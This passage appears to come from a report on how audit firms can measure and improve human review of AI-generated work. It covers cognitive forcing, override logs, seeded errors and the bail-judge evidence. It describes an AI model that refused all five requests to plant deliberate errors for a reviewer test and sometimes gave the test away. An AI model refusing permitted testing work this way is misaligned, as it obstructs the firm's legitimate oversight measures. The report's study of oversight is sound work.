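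Time pressure had no statistically significant overall effect on accuracy, and Rosbach and colleagues note that other experiments have found people relying less on automation when hurried. The research doesn't show how many minutes a reviewer needs to check a lease summary, but a firm could find out by timing some careful reviews of its own and counting the errors caught.

Time spent is weak evidence of thought. A specialist may recognise a standard clause in 30 seconds, while another reviewer may leave the document open during lunch. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can read a 40-page lease in 15 seconds. But a minimum review time hides them. If the approval button stays locked for three minutes, a reviewer who would have clicked after five seconds has the same recorded time as one who spent the three minutes reading.

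### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before they accept an answer. It was used in medicine before it was applied to AI tools, for example by asking doctors to rule out an alternative diagnosis. With an AI tool, the best-known form is to have the reviewer commit to a view before seeing the AI's answer, which should reduce anchoring.

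Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an experiment on AI advice with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace whichever ingredient contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the cognitive forcing conditions, participants either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

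| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled how often people were right when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It made almost no difference to overall performance. Working back from these averages, people with cognitive forcing were right on about 67% of the meals that the AI got right, compared with about 72% for people who saw the explanation immediately. The gain on the AI's errors seems to have come with a small loss on its correct answers.

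The three forms of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. That wait is a kind of minimum review time, but it came before the AI's suggestion instead of before approval, so people could only look at the meal while they waited. If an auditor has to wait three minutes with the AI's conclusion already on screen, they can use that time to become more comfortable with it.

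Participants rated the systems with cognitive forcing as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but did not rate them as significantly harder to use or less appealing. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The benefit of cognitive forcing was larger, on average, for people who enjoy demanding thought.

Newer results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods were especially ineffective for participants who don't enjoy demanding thought.

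In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions came after people had seen the AI's work, so the study tested forced reflection rather than the effect of forming a view beforehand.

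People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts. They accepted significantly fewer than people who answered what-if questions, though the difference was small, but not significantly fewer than people who had no questions. The ranking is also uncertain, because a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no questions, even though the assumptions group had higher average accuracy. The model may have reversed right and wrong answers, since it also shows the flawed drafts as easier to judge when people actually did worse on them.

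The questions did not significantly increase people's mental workload. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, even though people who answered them accepted flawed drafts most often. A firm that chose between designs by surveying its reviewers could easily pick the wrong one.

### A protocol for accounting judgements

In November, Huang, Xiao and Wang's *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposed a four-stage protocol that adds a prior view to an accountant's workflow. The protocol could be used, for example, to set a bad-debt provision, the amount a company sets aside for customers who won't pay.

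Suppose customers owe a wholesaler £10 million, and it has set aside £350,000 for bad debts. The auditor considers differences above £200,000 material. Past losses were 1% on debts not yet due, 5% on those up to 90 days late and 40% on older ones.

| Debt | Amount | Past loss rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | £8.0m | 1% | £80,000 |
| Up to 90 days late | £1.5m | 5% | £75,000 |
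| More than 90 days late | £0.5m | 40% | £200,000 |
| Total | £10.0m | | £355,000 |

1. **Independent estimate.** Before seeing any AI output, the auditor records an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0% to 100%. The auditor knows that a retailer owing £600,000, which is up to 90 days late, has announced shop closures. They expect to lose half of that debt and use past loss rates for the rest, which gives £625,000. They are 60% confident.
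2. **Sourced output with uncertainty.** The AI's recommendation then appears, with a source for each claim. It also lists missing information, unresolved assumptions and anything that would change the conclusion. It gives no confidence percentage unless someone has tested its calibration. Here the tool applies the past loss rates, arrives at £355,000 and supports the client's figure. It cites a bank statement showing that the retailer paid £400,000 after the year end, and notes that it had no information about customers' finances.
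3. **Three verification questions.** The auditor rates their agreement from 1 to 7, says what evidence they used that the AI did not (or the reverse), and explains where their reasoning differs. They answer 3. They used the news of the closures, the tool used the bank statement, and they don't think past loss rates suit a retailer in trouble. They open the bank statement and confirm the payment.
4. **Documented conclusion.** Only £200,000 of the retailer's debt is still at risk. Expecting to lose half of that brings the auditor's estimate down to £425,000. The provision is £75,000 too low, which isn't material by itself, so the auditor records the difference, accepts the provision and signs.

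The auditor and the tool each had evidence that the other lacked. If the auditor had seen £355,000 first, they might have accepted it without thinking about the retailer. A manager can also see from the record why the estimate fell by £200,000. If it had fallen that far without new evidence, the manager could reasonably suspect anchoring.

The auditor can also withhold a conclusion. Without that option, a correct calculation could easily be filed as a finished judgement. Huang and colleagues give an invented example in which loans of 1,000,000, a 3% chance of default and a 40% loss on default produce an expected loss of 12,000. The arithmetic is right, but nobody has established whether the loans are in the correct risk category or whether the forecasts are adequate. The record therefore includes the 12,000 but no conclusion on the provision.

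Nobody has tested whether the protocol improves accountants' judgements. Huang and colleagues tested software that checks whether the steps happened in order and whether the record is complete. It gave the intended results on their invented cases, including one in which a record passed even though its text asked for one amount and its data fields identified another. Two people also used the accompanying scheme to classify 20 invented accounting tasks. They agreed on the stage of work for all 20 and on the kind of thinking required for 18.

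In another test, an ordinary keyword search looked for 18 figures in three banks' annual reports. It ranked the intended page first for 13 and in the top three for all 18. In one of the five misses, the search was for a £36 million loss allowance on certain Barclays mortgages, but it found another page about mortgages, where £36 million was the total of a different adjustment. An auditor who only checked that the number appeared on the cited page would not have noticed the mismatch.

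Huang and colleagues propose a trial comparing different kinds of AI help and verification. Everyone in it would give an independent estimate first, so the trial couldn't show whether estimating first helps. Testing that would require another group that sees the AI's answer immediately.

### Where a prior view is worth the time

A prior view is most useful when no document settles the question, as with the retailer's debt. If a tool extracts a debt limit from a loan agreement, guessing the limit beforehand adds nothing, and the reviewer should read the clause and any amendments. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish work that someone can check by tracing or recalculation from work that requires choosing between defensible assumptions. A single provision involves both, so the auditor can check the loan balances against the ledger and form a prior view only of the assumptions.

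Forming a view first also helps when the AI's output is a list. The FRC suggests that a reviewer of an AI-generated list of audit risks might identify risks independently, but doesn't say whether to do this before or after reading the list. Doing it before is better, because reading a list of plausible risks can make it hard to think of others. Ten minutes may be enough.

The cost rule for reviews can be adapted to this choice. A prior view is worth adding when

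p × g × L > e

where p and L are, as before, the chance of an error and the loss if nobody corrects it, g is the increase in the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and e is the cost of forming the view. Suppose it costs £40 of the auditor's time, and g is 19 percentage points, as in the meal experiment. If an uncorrected error costs £5,000, a prior view is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 4.2%. If the error costs £100,000, the threshold is about 0.2%. If the prior view also leads the auditor to reject another 5% of right answers, at £200 each, the thresholds rise to about 5.2% and 0.3%. The 19 points come from people choosing ingredients, so a firm should replace them with its own figure as soon as it has one.

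A reviewer who couldn't do the work unaided will only write down a guess before seeing the AI's answer. They may then defend that guess even if the AI's answer is better, since people can anchor on their own first estimates too. In such cases, a specialist should provide the initial view.

Recording a yes-or-no judgement can take seconds, but examining enough evidence to form a view worth recording takes longer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants used a slider to show how likely they thought each of two answers was before the AI's answer appeared, and moved it again afterwards. An auditor could record how likely a client is to break a covenant next year in the same way, adding a sentence on the main reason.

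Forming prior views also takes time away from ordinary reviews. At 20 minutes each, doing this for all 200 items in the earlier queue would take about 67 hours. A reviewer with five hours could instead spend 20 minutes forming a prior view on each of the five hardest judgements, which would leave six minutes each for 33 other items.

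## Recording overrides and measuring their quality

An audit file usually contains the finished workpaper but not the AI draft. If a reviewer corrected the draft, the file doesn't show the correction, so the firm can't count the errors its reviewers catch or the good drafts they spoil. To measure either, the firm has to record each decision when the reviewer makes it.

### What to record

Suppose a reviewer catches the covenant error from earlier, in which the tool left leases out of debt and got a ratio of 2.7, below the limit of 3.0, when the true ratio was 3.1. A full record of that override might look like this:

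| Field | Example | What the firm can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Output and version | "Covenant met, ratio 2.7", version 4.2 of the tool | Compare error rates before and after an update |
| Sources shown | Clause 8, note 14, income statement | See whether the screen gave the reviewer enough to find the error |
| Reviewer | Name, grade, date | Ask questions, plan training |
| Trigger | Loan above £20 million | Count the errors that each trigger finds |
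| Decision | Override of an all-clear | Separate rejected all-clears from dismissed warnings |
| What changed | 2.7 to 3.1, "met" to "breached" | Judge how serious the error was |
| Reason | Tool ignored the agreement's definition of debt | Find faults that recur across audits |
| Evidence consulted | Clause 1, note 17 | Check that the reason holds |
| Later outcome | Bank confirmed the breach in April | Learn whether the override was right |

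Software can fill in most of these fields and identify what changed by comparing the draft with the approved version. The reviewer needs to type only the reason and the evidence. The last field will often stay blank for months or permanently.

The firm also has to define which edits count as overrides. One workable rule is to count any change to a figure, a conclusion or the work the team will do next, and to ignore changes of wording. Without such a rule, one office could report 30 overrides and another 300, even if both review in the same way.

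Reasons for overrides are easier to count if the reviewer picks a cause from a short list and adds a sentence of explanation. The list might include a wrong source, a misread source, missing information and faulty reasoning. It also needs an entry for a difference of judgement, because a reviewer may replace the tool's loan-loss estimate with another that is equally defensible. A firm that counts such overrides as errors will underestimate the tool's accuracy.

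Recording a good reason for an override can also help the team find errors elsewhere. In a worked example from the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), a tool flags some journals (manual entries in the accounts) because their values are unusual for entries with that description. The team finds that the flagged values are correct, then realises that the unflagged entries with the same description may be the risky ones. It checks those too and finds genuine transactions with wrong descriptions. If the team had recorded only "false alarm", nobody would have had a reason to check the unflagged entries.

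### Reasons for approvals

Most forms ask for an explanation only when the reviewer disagrees, which makes approval the easy choice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who treats an algorithm's recommendation as a default and is reluctant to deviate from it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found evidence of a similar effect among American bail judges, who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results fit the idea that a mistake has milder consequences for a judge who can point to a recommendation.

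A firm can also require reasons for some approvals. Suppose an explanation takes three minutes to write, and the software requires one for every override and for a random tenth of approvals. The average approval then takes 18 seconds of writing, so an override still takes ten times as long. To even this out, the software could show the approve and reject buttons only after a reviewer records what evidence they consulted. An override would then need only one extra sentence.

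The sampled explanations are still useful because they show what reviewers do when they approve. The software should choose which approvals need an explanation only after the reviewer has approved, so that nobody can limit their careful reading to the approvals they will have to explain.

### What the documentation standards require

Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), auditors must record who did the work and when they finished it, who reviewed it, and the date and extent of the review. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit should be able to understand the work and the significant judgements from the file. But not every workpaper needs its own evidence of review. Auditors also need not keep notes of preliminary thinking or superseded drafts, which arguably include AI drafts that a reviewer has corrected.

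The American rules are similar. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires the file to show clearly that the work was done, who did it, who reviewed it and when. Auditors must also document disagreements within the team about final conclusions on significant matters. Software isn't a team member, so this requirement doesn't cover an auditor's disagreement with a tool. But if a junior rejects the tool's conclusion on revenue and the partner overrules the junior, the team probably has to document that disagreement.

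Both standards require auditors to document how they addressed information that contradicts their conclusion on a significant matter. If a tool warns that a client has overstated its revenue and the auditor dismisses the warning, the file should normally include both the warning and the auditor's response. If the tool wrongly reports no problem and a reviewer corrects it, it is easier to treat the tool's output as a superseded draft and leave it out of the file. An audit file that meets the standards is therefore likely to contain more information about dismissed warnings than about the tool errors that reviewers caught.

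The FRC's 2025 guidance divides the documentation of AI tools between the firm's central records and the audit file:

| | Kept centrally | Kept on the audit file |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How the firm developed and tested it, and when it approved and retired each version | A brief description and the version used |
| Its use | When the tool is suitable, and the training available, including ways to reduce automation bias | Why the team thought it suitable, with any settings, data or prompts the team supplied |
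| Its output | | How the team used the output to reach a conclusion or plan further work |

The FRC expects firms to keep more central documentation on tools they use more widely. In the board-minutes example from its 2026 guidance, the auditor records on file that a tool helped focus the review, and how the tool's output affected further work and conclusions. In the contract-review example, the file also lists the selected contracts, the warning signs in each and the tests the auditor performed.

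None of this is a log of overrides. The guidance also distinguishes between tools that perform audit procedures and other tools, such as those that write first drafts of workpapers. Firms may not need to record their use of these other tools on the audit file. A firm could therefore follow the guidance fully and not know how often its reviewers reject a draft.

The FRC's reason for restraint is that too much documentation takes time away from the audit. The solution is probably to keep the override log centrally and have software write most of it. The audit file would then need only what supports the conclusion, such as the agreement's definition of debt and the corrected ratio. Some public auditors could build on existing practice. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada, for example, tells reviewers to write review notes when a document needs changes or follow-up, and notes on AI drafts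 could also go into the log.

### A log or a signature

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects more than the auditing standards do. Its *Human review* advises organisations to log every case in which a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons, and to log reviewers' decisions more generally, including what they considered. An organisation should be able to review those decisions again and overturn them, for example if it has "one rogue human reviewer".

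The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) is less demanding. A responsible person has to confirm that the output is correct and suitable for use, and that they will answer for it if it is wrong. An existing approval, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket, is often enough. A separate log of reviews is needed only "if deemed appropriate", though higher-risk uses require more detail.

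These positions differ partly because they serve different purposes. Oregon wants someone to be accountable, and a signature achieves that. The ICO is concerned with decisions that seriously affect people and wants evidence that human involvement was meaningful, which a signature alone does little to show.

Auditors have relied too heavily on signatures before. Goldman, Landes and Mayes report that peer reviewers, who inspect the work of other American audit firms, found many cases in which auditors thought signing off a step in the audit programme was enough to document a detailed test. Oregon's approach is reasonable for an AI translation of a routine letter. When the audit relies on the output, the firm needs a log like the ICO's that includes approvals, because no one can tell from overrides alone what reviewers missed.

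### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers override, is the easiest statistic to take from a log, but it is almost meaningless alone. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each override 60 outputs. Both have an override rate of 6%, even if one overrode only wrong outputs and the other overrode only correct ones.

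| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 | 20 |
| Needless overrides | 20 | 40 |
| Override precision | 67% | 33% |
| Error capture rate | 40% | 20% |
| Errors after review | 80 | 120 |

Reviewers A and B both have an override rate of 6%. But without review there would have been 100 errors, and Reviewer A reduces that number to 80 while Reviewer B increases it to 120.

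The measures in the table are:

error capture rate = wrong outputs overridden ÷ all wrong outputs

override precision = wrong outputs overridden ÷ all overrides

errors after review = wrong outputs − wrong outputs overridden + needless overrides

The last formula assumes that overriding a wrong output always fixes it and that overriding a right one always spoils it. But a reviewer may replace a wrong ratio with another wrong ratio, or needlessly send a draft back for rework and get the same correct answer. If the second happened with half of Reviewer B's needless overrides, 100 errors would remain, the same as with no review. The record should therefore show what changed as well as the decision.

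Reviewer B is better than chance at picking out wrong outputs. Sixty random overrides would include about six wrong outputs, and B's included 20. B still does harm because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so there are many more chances for a needless override.

Whether B is worth having depends on what the mistakes cost. If an uncorrected error costs L and a needless override costs k, the overrides do more good than harm when

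override precision > k ÷ (k + L)

With the earlier figures of £5,000 for an error and £200 for wasted work, overrides save money when precision exceeds about 4%. B then prevents £100,000 of losses at a cost of £8,000, before counting the reviewer's time. If a needless override instead dismisses a real problem in the client's accounts and also costs £5,000, precision has to exceed 50%, and B's overrides cost twice what they save. A firm should therefore calculate precision separately for rejected all-clears and dismissed warnings.

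### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two things that these measures mix together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a reviewer can tell wrong output from right. The threshold, or criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer wants before objecting. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a proposal for testing how well people work with AI, the Straits Institute for Applied AI (2026) uses the standard formulas:

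d′ = z(error capture rate) − z(needless override rate)

c = −½ × [z(error capture rate) + z(needless override rate)]

The needless override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing, and a higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to override.

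Reviewer A overrides 40% of wrong outputs and 2.2% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.76 and a c of 1.13. Reviewer B has a similar c, 1.27, but a d′ of only 0.86. So they are about equally willing to object, but A is much better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. The trusting reviewer from earlier became more willing to object after a stern memo, so c fell from 0.95 to 0.17, but d′ stayed at 1.39.

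A related formula gives the best threshold. If correct decisions carry no bonus of their own, it reduces to

β = (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a needless override ÷ cost of a missed error)

The reviewer should override when the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one. If 900 outputs are right, 100 are wrong, and a needless override costs as much as a missed error, β is 9, so the reviewer needs strong evidence to override. If a needless override costs £200 and a missed error £5,000, β falls to 0.36, and the reviewer should override even when the evidence slightly favours the tool. Auditors won't do this calculation in practice, but it shows why a single instruction such as "be sceptical" can't suit both cases.

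A firm that measures only the errors caught can mistake a reviewer that rejects most correct work for an excellent one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Some recommendations contained a planted error, and the evidence that exposed it was always visible. The researchers varied how much the recommending assistant claimed to have checked. The LLMs caught at least 99% of the errors on average, however much it claimed. But when it claimed more, some of them became more suspicious, and one went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

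Chen and colleagues also recorded whether each rejection named the requirement that the recommendation actually broke, and 98% did. A firm can check the reasons in its log the same way to find rejections that were correct only by luck, such as when a reviewer rejects a wrong lease summary because of its tone.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Experiments on AI advice often report accuracy and how often people agree with the AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that neither measure shows whether the AI's recommendation has changed how much evidence people want before they decide. The weight of advice, the measure Ulla and Commerford used in their patent experiment, doesn't show whether people were right to move towards the AI's figure.

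Some researchers instead split appropriate reliance into two shares, which requires people to answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. Suppose an auditor was initially wrong and the AI right on 20 judgements, and the auditor switched to the AI's answer on 12. On another 10, the auditor was initially right and the AI wrong, and the auditor kept the original answer on 6. Both shares are 60%. Neither share means much alone, because someone who always follows the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

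Measuring accuracy and these two shares requires a known right answer, which many audit judgements lack. A field experiment in selective college admissions, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), used a measure that doesn't require one. The researchers varied which of two equally defensible algorithmic inputs the reviewer saw, while keeping the application and the reviewer the same.

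An audit firm could test how much a model influences its auditors by showing each of them, at random, an estimate from one of two equally good models. Suppose the models put a bank's loan losses at £9 million and £11 million, and the auditors' conclusions average £9.4 million and £10.6 million respectively. Then 60% of the difference between the models has carried over into the conclusions. This shows that the conclusions depend substantially on which model the auditors saw, though it doesn't show which estimate is right.

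### What happened when other professionals overrode algorithms

The best field evidence on the quality of overrides comes from American bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about releasing a defendant before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

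The two groups seem to have used extra information differently. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, the better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The worse judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, though this was a weak predictor of whether a defendant would cause trouble. This explanation is tentative because there were only 62 judges, but it suggests a use for the reason field in an override log. If a reviewer often gives an unfamiliar supplier name as the reason for an override, the firm can check whether unfamiliar names are associated with errors.

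Overrides can also reflect prejudice. In Virginia, where judges received risk scores for sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that a convict's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the algorithm's advice. Black convicts tended to get longer sentences. An audit firm is less likely to see that exact pattern, but it could check whether its auditors dismiss warnings more often for large or long-standing clients.

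Two randomised trials had less negative results. *Man and machine* describes a trial with 1,891 cases in which judges followed the algorithm 70% of the time, and their decisions did not differ significantly in quality from those of judges without it. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a trial with hundreds of child protection professionals in which information from an algorithm improved decisions, although the workers did not simply follow its predictions.

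Auditors may do better than the bail judges when they check a covenant summary, because they can open the agreement and see whether the summary is right. The bail judges had to predict how a person would behave, which is closer to estimating a bank's future loan losses. A firm has no good reason to assume that its experienced staff override such predictions well until it has measured the quality of their overrides.

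### Finding out who was right

The bail researchers could not learn whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Audit firms have a similar problem, because usually nobody looks at a draft again after an auditor approves it. A manager's query, an inspector's finding or a restatement of the accounts can later reveal some of the errors, but not all. A firm that treats every uncorrected approval as right will therefore overestimate its reviewers' accuracy.

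Outcomes can also mislead, because an auditor's judgement should be assessed on the evidence available at the time. If a bank set aside £10 million for losses and then lost £14 million, the auditor who accepted the £10 million may have made a reasonable judgement before an unexpected recession.

Blind re-performance is slower but more reliable. A second qualified auditor does the work from the source documents without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. The firm can do this for only some of the items. For Reviewer A, it might redo all 60 overrides and a random 94 of the 940 approvals. Suppose it finds that 40 of the overrides were right and six of the sampled approvals were wrong. At that rate, about 60 of the 940 approvals were wrong, so A caught 40 of about 100 errors.

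This method measures override precision much better than error capture. For Reviewer B, the same check would find 20 good overrides, compared with A's 40, which is an obvious difference. But it would find about eight wrong approvals, compared with A's six, and that difference could easily be chance. Six errors in 94 approvals are consistent with about 28 to 124 errors among all of A's approvals, so A's error capture rate could be anywhere from 24% to 59%. A firm that wants to compare individual reviewers should also assign outputs to them at random, because otherwise the best reviewer may look worst due to getting the hardest contracts.

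Some judgements have no single right answer, so a firm can ask a few specialists to judge the same item independently and keep the full range of their answers. If three specialists estimate a bank's losses at £11 million, £12 million and £14 million, a reviewer who rejected the tool's estimate of £8 million was probably right. If a reviewer changed the tool's estimate from £12 million to £13 million, the specialists' answers can't show whether the change was right or wrong, and the firm should leave it out of the scores.

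### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that the firm places in a review queue to see whether reviewers find it. The firm already knows the answer, so it gets a result as soon as the reviewer decides. The ICO suggests a similar test, which it calls "mystery shopping", and Anthropic's test with dangerous commands was another example.

If reviewers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, their error capture rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. If they catch 80 of 200, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%. For one reviewer who catches 4 of 10, the interval is 17% to 69%, so seeding can't rank individual reviewers unless each of them sees many seeded errors.

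The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they caught 30 real errors and their capture rate is 40%, there were probably about 75 in total (30 ÷ 0.4), so they missed about 45. Using the ends of the interval, the total could be from about 55 to 110. This works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange.

The log is the best source of seeds because it lists mistakes the tool has actually made. The firm should copy mistakes that are hard to spot as well as obvious ones, and include omissions. It also has to make each seed consistent with the rest of the document. If someone changes a debt limit from 3.0 to 3.5 in one sentence but leaves 3.0 in the table below, a reviewer can catch the seed without opening the agreement.

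Asking an AI model to put errors in its own draft, to test whether reviewers catch them, may not work. When the Straits Institute told a model to state a falsehood about the material in front of it, the model refused all five times. Sometimes it explained why, which revealed that an error was supposed to be planted. The institute now uses ordinary code to insert errors after the model has replied. It also includes true but surprising statements alongside the errors and deducts marks for changing them, because a test that counts only the errors caught would reward people for distrusting everything. The institute is developing a commercial test and has tried its scoring only on simulated candidates, but both methods are sensible for an audit firm.

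Seeds carry an obvious danger, which is that one could end up in a real audit. Several precautions would help:

- Alter only the AI's output, never the client's documents.
- Restore the correct output and tell the reviewer as soon as they decide, before they can email the client about an invented breach.
- Prevent sign-off while any seed remains in the queue.
- Have someone outside the team check that the number of seeds removed equals the number placed.

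Auditors have to remove any seeds by the deadline for assembling the final file, which is 60 days after the audit report in the UK and 14 days after its release in the US. After that, they may add an explanation but cannot delete documentation, so a forgotten seed would stay on the file for years. A firm could avoid the risk by seeding copies of finished audits instead, though reviewers may take less care when they know that nothing depends on the result.

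Reviewers will also find out that seeding happens, since the first to be told they missed a seed will mention it to colleagues. It is better to announce the seeding and keep its timing secret. Some reviewers will then read more carefully, which improves the audits, but if the firm seeds for only one week a year, the results will overstate how well reviewers usually perform. Seeding at a low rate all year avoids this because it tests reviewers under normal working conditions.

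The seeding rate has to be low. Suppose a queue of 200 outputs contains four real errors. Adding 20 seeded errors raises the share of wrong outputs from 2% to 11%, and reviewers who keep finding errors will look harder. But at one seed per 100 outputs, placing 50 seeds takes 5,000 outputs. That might be five years' work for one reviewer or a month's for a large practice, which is another reason to measure teams and types of output before individuals.

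### Acting on the results

The FRC suggests that monitoring a tool can help firms decide when to use it, how to train people and whether to change its design. Which of these needs attention depends on the pattern of overrides.

| What the firm finds | A likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Many missed errors, few needless overrides | Reviewers are rushed, or object only when certain | More time, and a clear statement of what a missed error costs |
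| Few missed errors, many needless overrides | Reviewers distrust the tool or have had too many warnings | Feedback that includes the right outputs they rejected |
| Many of both | Reviewers lack knowledge or useful evidence | A specialist, or a better screen |
| Frequent overrides, nearly all of them right | The tool is poor at this task | Repair the tool or restrict its use |
| Few errors in blind re-performance | The tool is good at this task | Fewer triggers, with random checks kept |

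Reviewers may have poor sensitivity because the screen leaves out information they need. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which success depends on whether useful cues are available and whether the person can recognise them. A firm can test which is missing by giving the same reviewers similar items with the full source documents open. If they catch many more errors, the firm should change the screen before retraining them.

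Developers can also use the log to improve the tool, but only after someone has checked the overrides. If 30 of 80 confirmed errors came from superseded agreements, the developers can make the tool look for amendments. If they fed Reviewer B's unchecked overrides back into the tool as corrections, two-thirds of those corrections would be wrong. The ICO advises controls to stop reviewers from introducing errors into an AI system's future decisions.

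If managers turn these measures into targets, a target for the override rate would do the most harm. Suppose a firm expects reviewers to override 6% of outputs, or 60 out of 1,000. Reviewers A and B both meet the target, so the firm can't use it to tell the good reviewer from the bad one. If the tool improves and only 50 outputs are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has to override ten correct ones to reach 60. Reviewers who are behind at the end of the month can always catch up by rejecting sound drafts. If the tool gets worse and 150 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who stops at 60 leaves at least 90 errors in place.

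Reviewers can also game targets for the better measures. A reviewer can reach 100% precision by overriding only the five most glaring errors and approving the other 95, or 100% error capture by overriding everything. Targets for both measures together are harder to game, but a reviewer can still keep doubtful overrides out of the count by recording real disagreements as changes of wording.

Firms should therefore not use the results to decide bonuses or appraisals, at least until they have enough data to judge one person fairly. Reviewers should still see their own results, including the seeded errors they missed and the correct outputs they rejected. Firms should share these within days, while reviewers remember what they looked at.

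## Whether human review improves the result, and what a second AI can check

A firm that measures its reviewers' overrides may find that the audit is no more accurate with reviewers than with the tool alone. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that organisations should expect this. His article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and states the case against relying on human review well.

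### The case against human oversight

Green begins with evidence that people are bad at the oversight these policies require of them. They follow wrong advice from algorithms, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight don't define the word, so an agency can comply without effective oversight.

He then argues that ineffective oversight is itself harmful, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. If an agency couldn't justify letting software decide alone, it can add a human reviewer and defend that arrangement. If the software harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker who approved the decision.

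The same thing could happen in an audit firm. Suppose auditors who summarise leases by hand get 4% of them wrong, and a tool gets 10% wrong. The firm adopts the tool only because it expects reviewers to catch 70% of the errors, which would leave 3% of summaries wrong. If reviewers actually catch only 20%, then 8% are wrong, twice as many as by hand.

Much of the research Green relies on concerns predictions about people, as in the bail hearings, so his pessimism applies more to loan-loss estimates than to lease summaries.

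Green wants agencies to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval based on that evidence, before they adopt an algorithm. He also wants them to monitor overrides after adoption. He does not conclude that they should remove human reviewers. In the lease example, a trial with seeded errors would have revealed the 20% catch rate in time for the firm to reject the tool. Audit has no obvious equivalent to public approval, though an inspector could ask to see the trial.

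Another reply is that responsibility has value apart from accuracy. A partner can explain a decision, refuse to sign, and lose their licence for signing carelessly, which gives the firm a reason to care whether the tool works. This is true, but the partner can take responsibility for choosing the tool, reading its test results and deciding how far to rely on it, without anyone approving every summary. Making a junior answer for errors that people hardly ever catch adds very little to the partner's responsibility.

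### People and ChatGPT checking published research

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams for work that resembles an audit. Each team had seven hours to reproduce the numbers in a published social science article from its data and code, look for errors in both, and propose two further statistical tests.

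Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the article, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the published results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
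| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams assisted by ChatGPT reproduced the results about as often as human-only teams, but they found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the article's claims. The differences in minor errors were not statistically significant. A manager who checked only whether each team had reproduced the results would have missed the gap in major errors.

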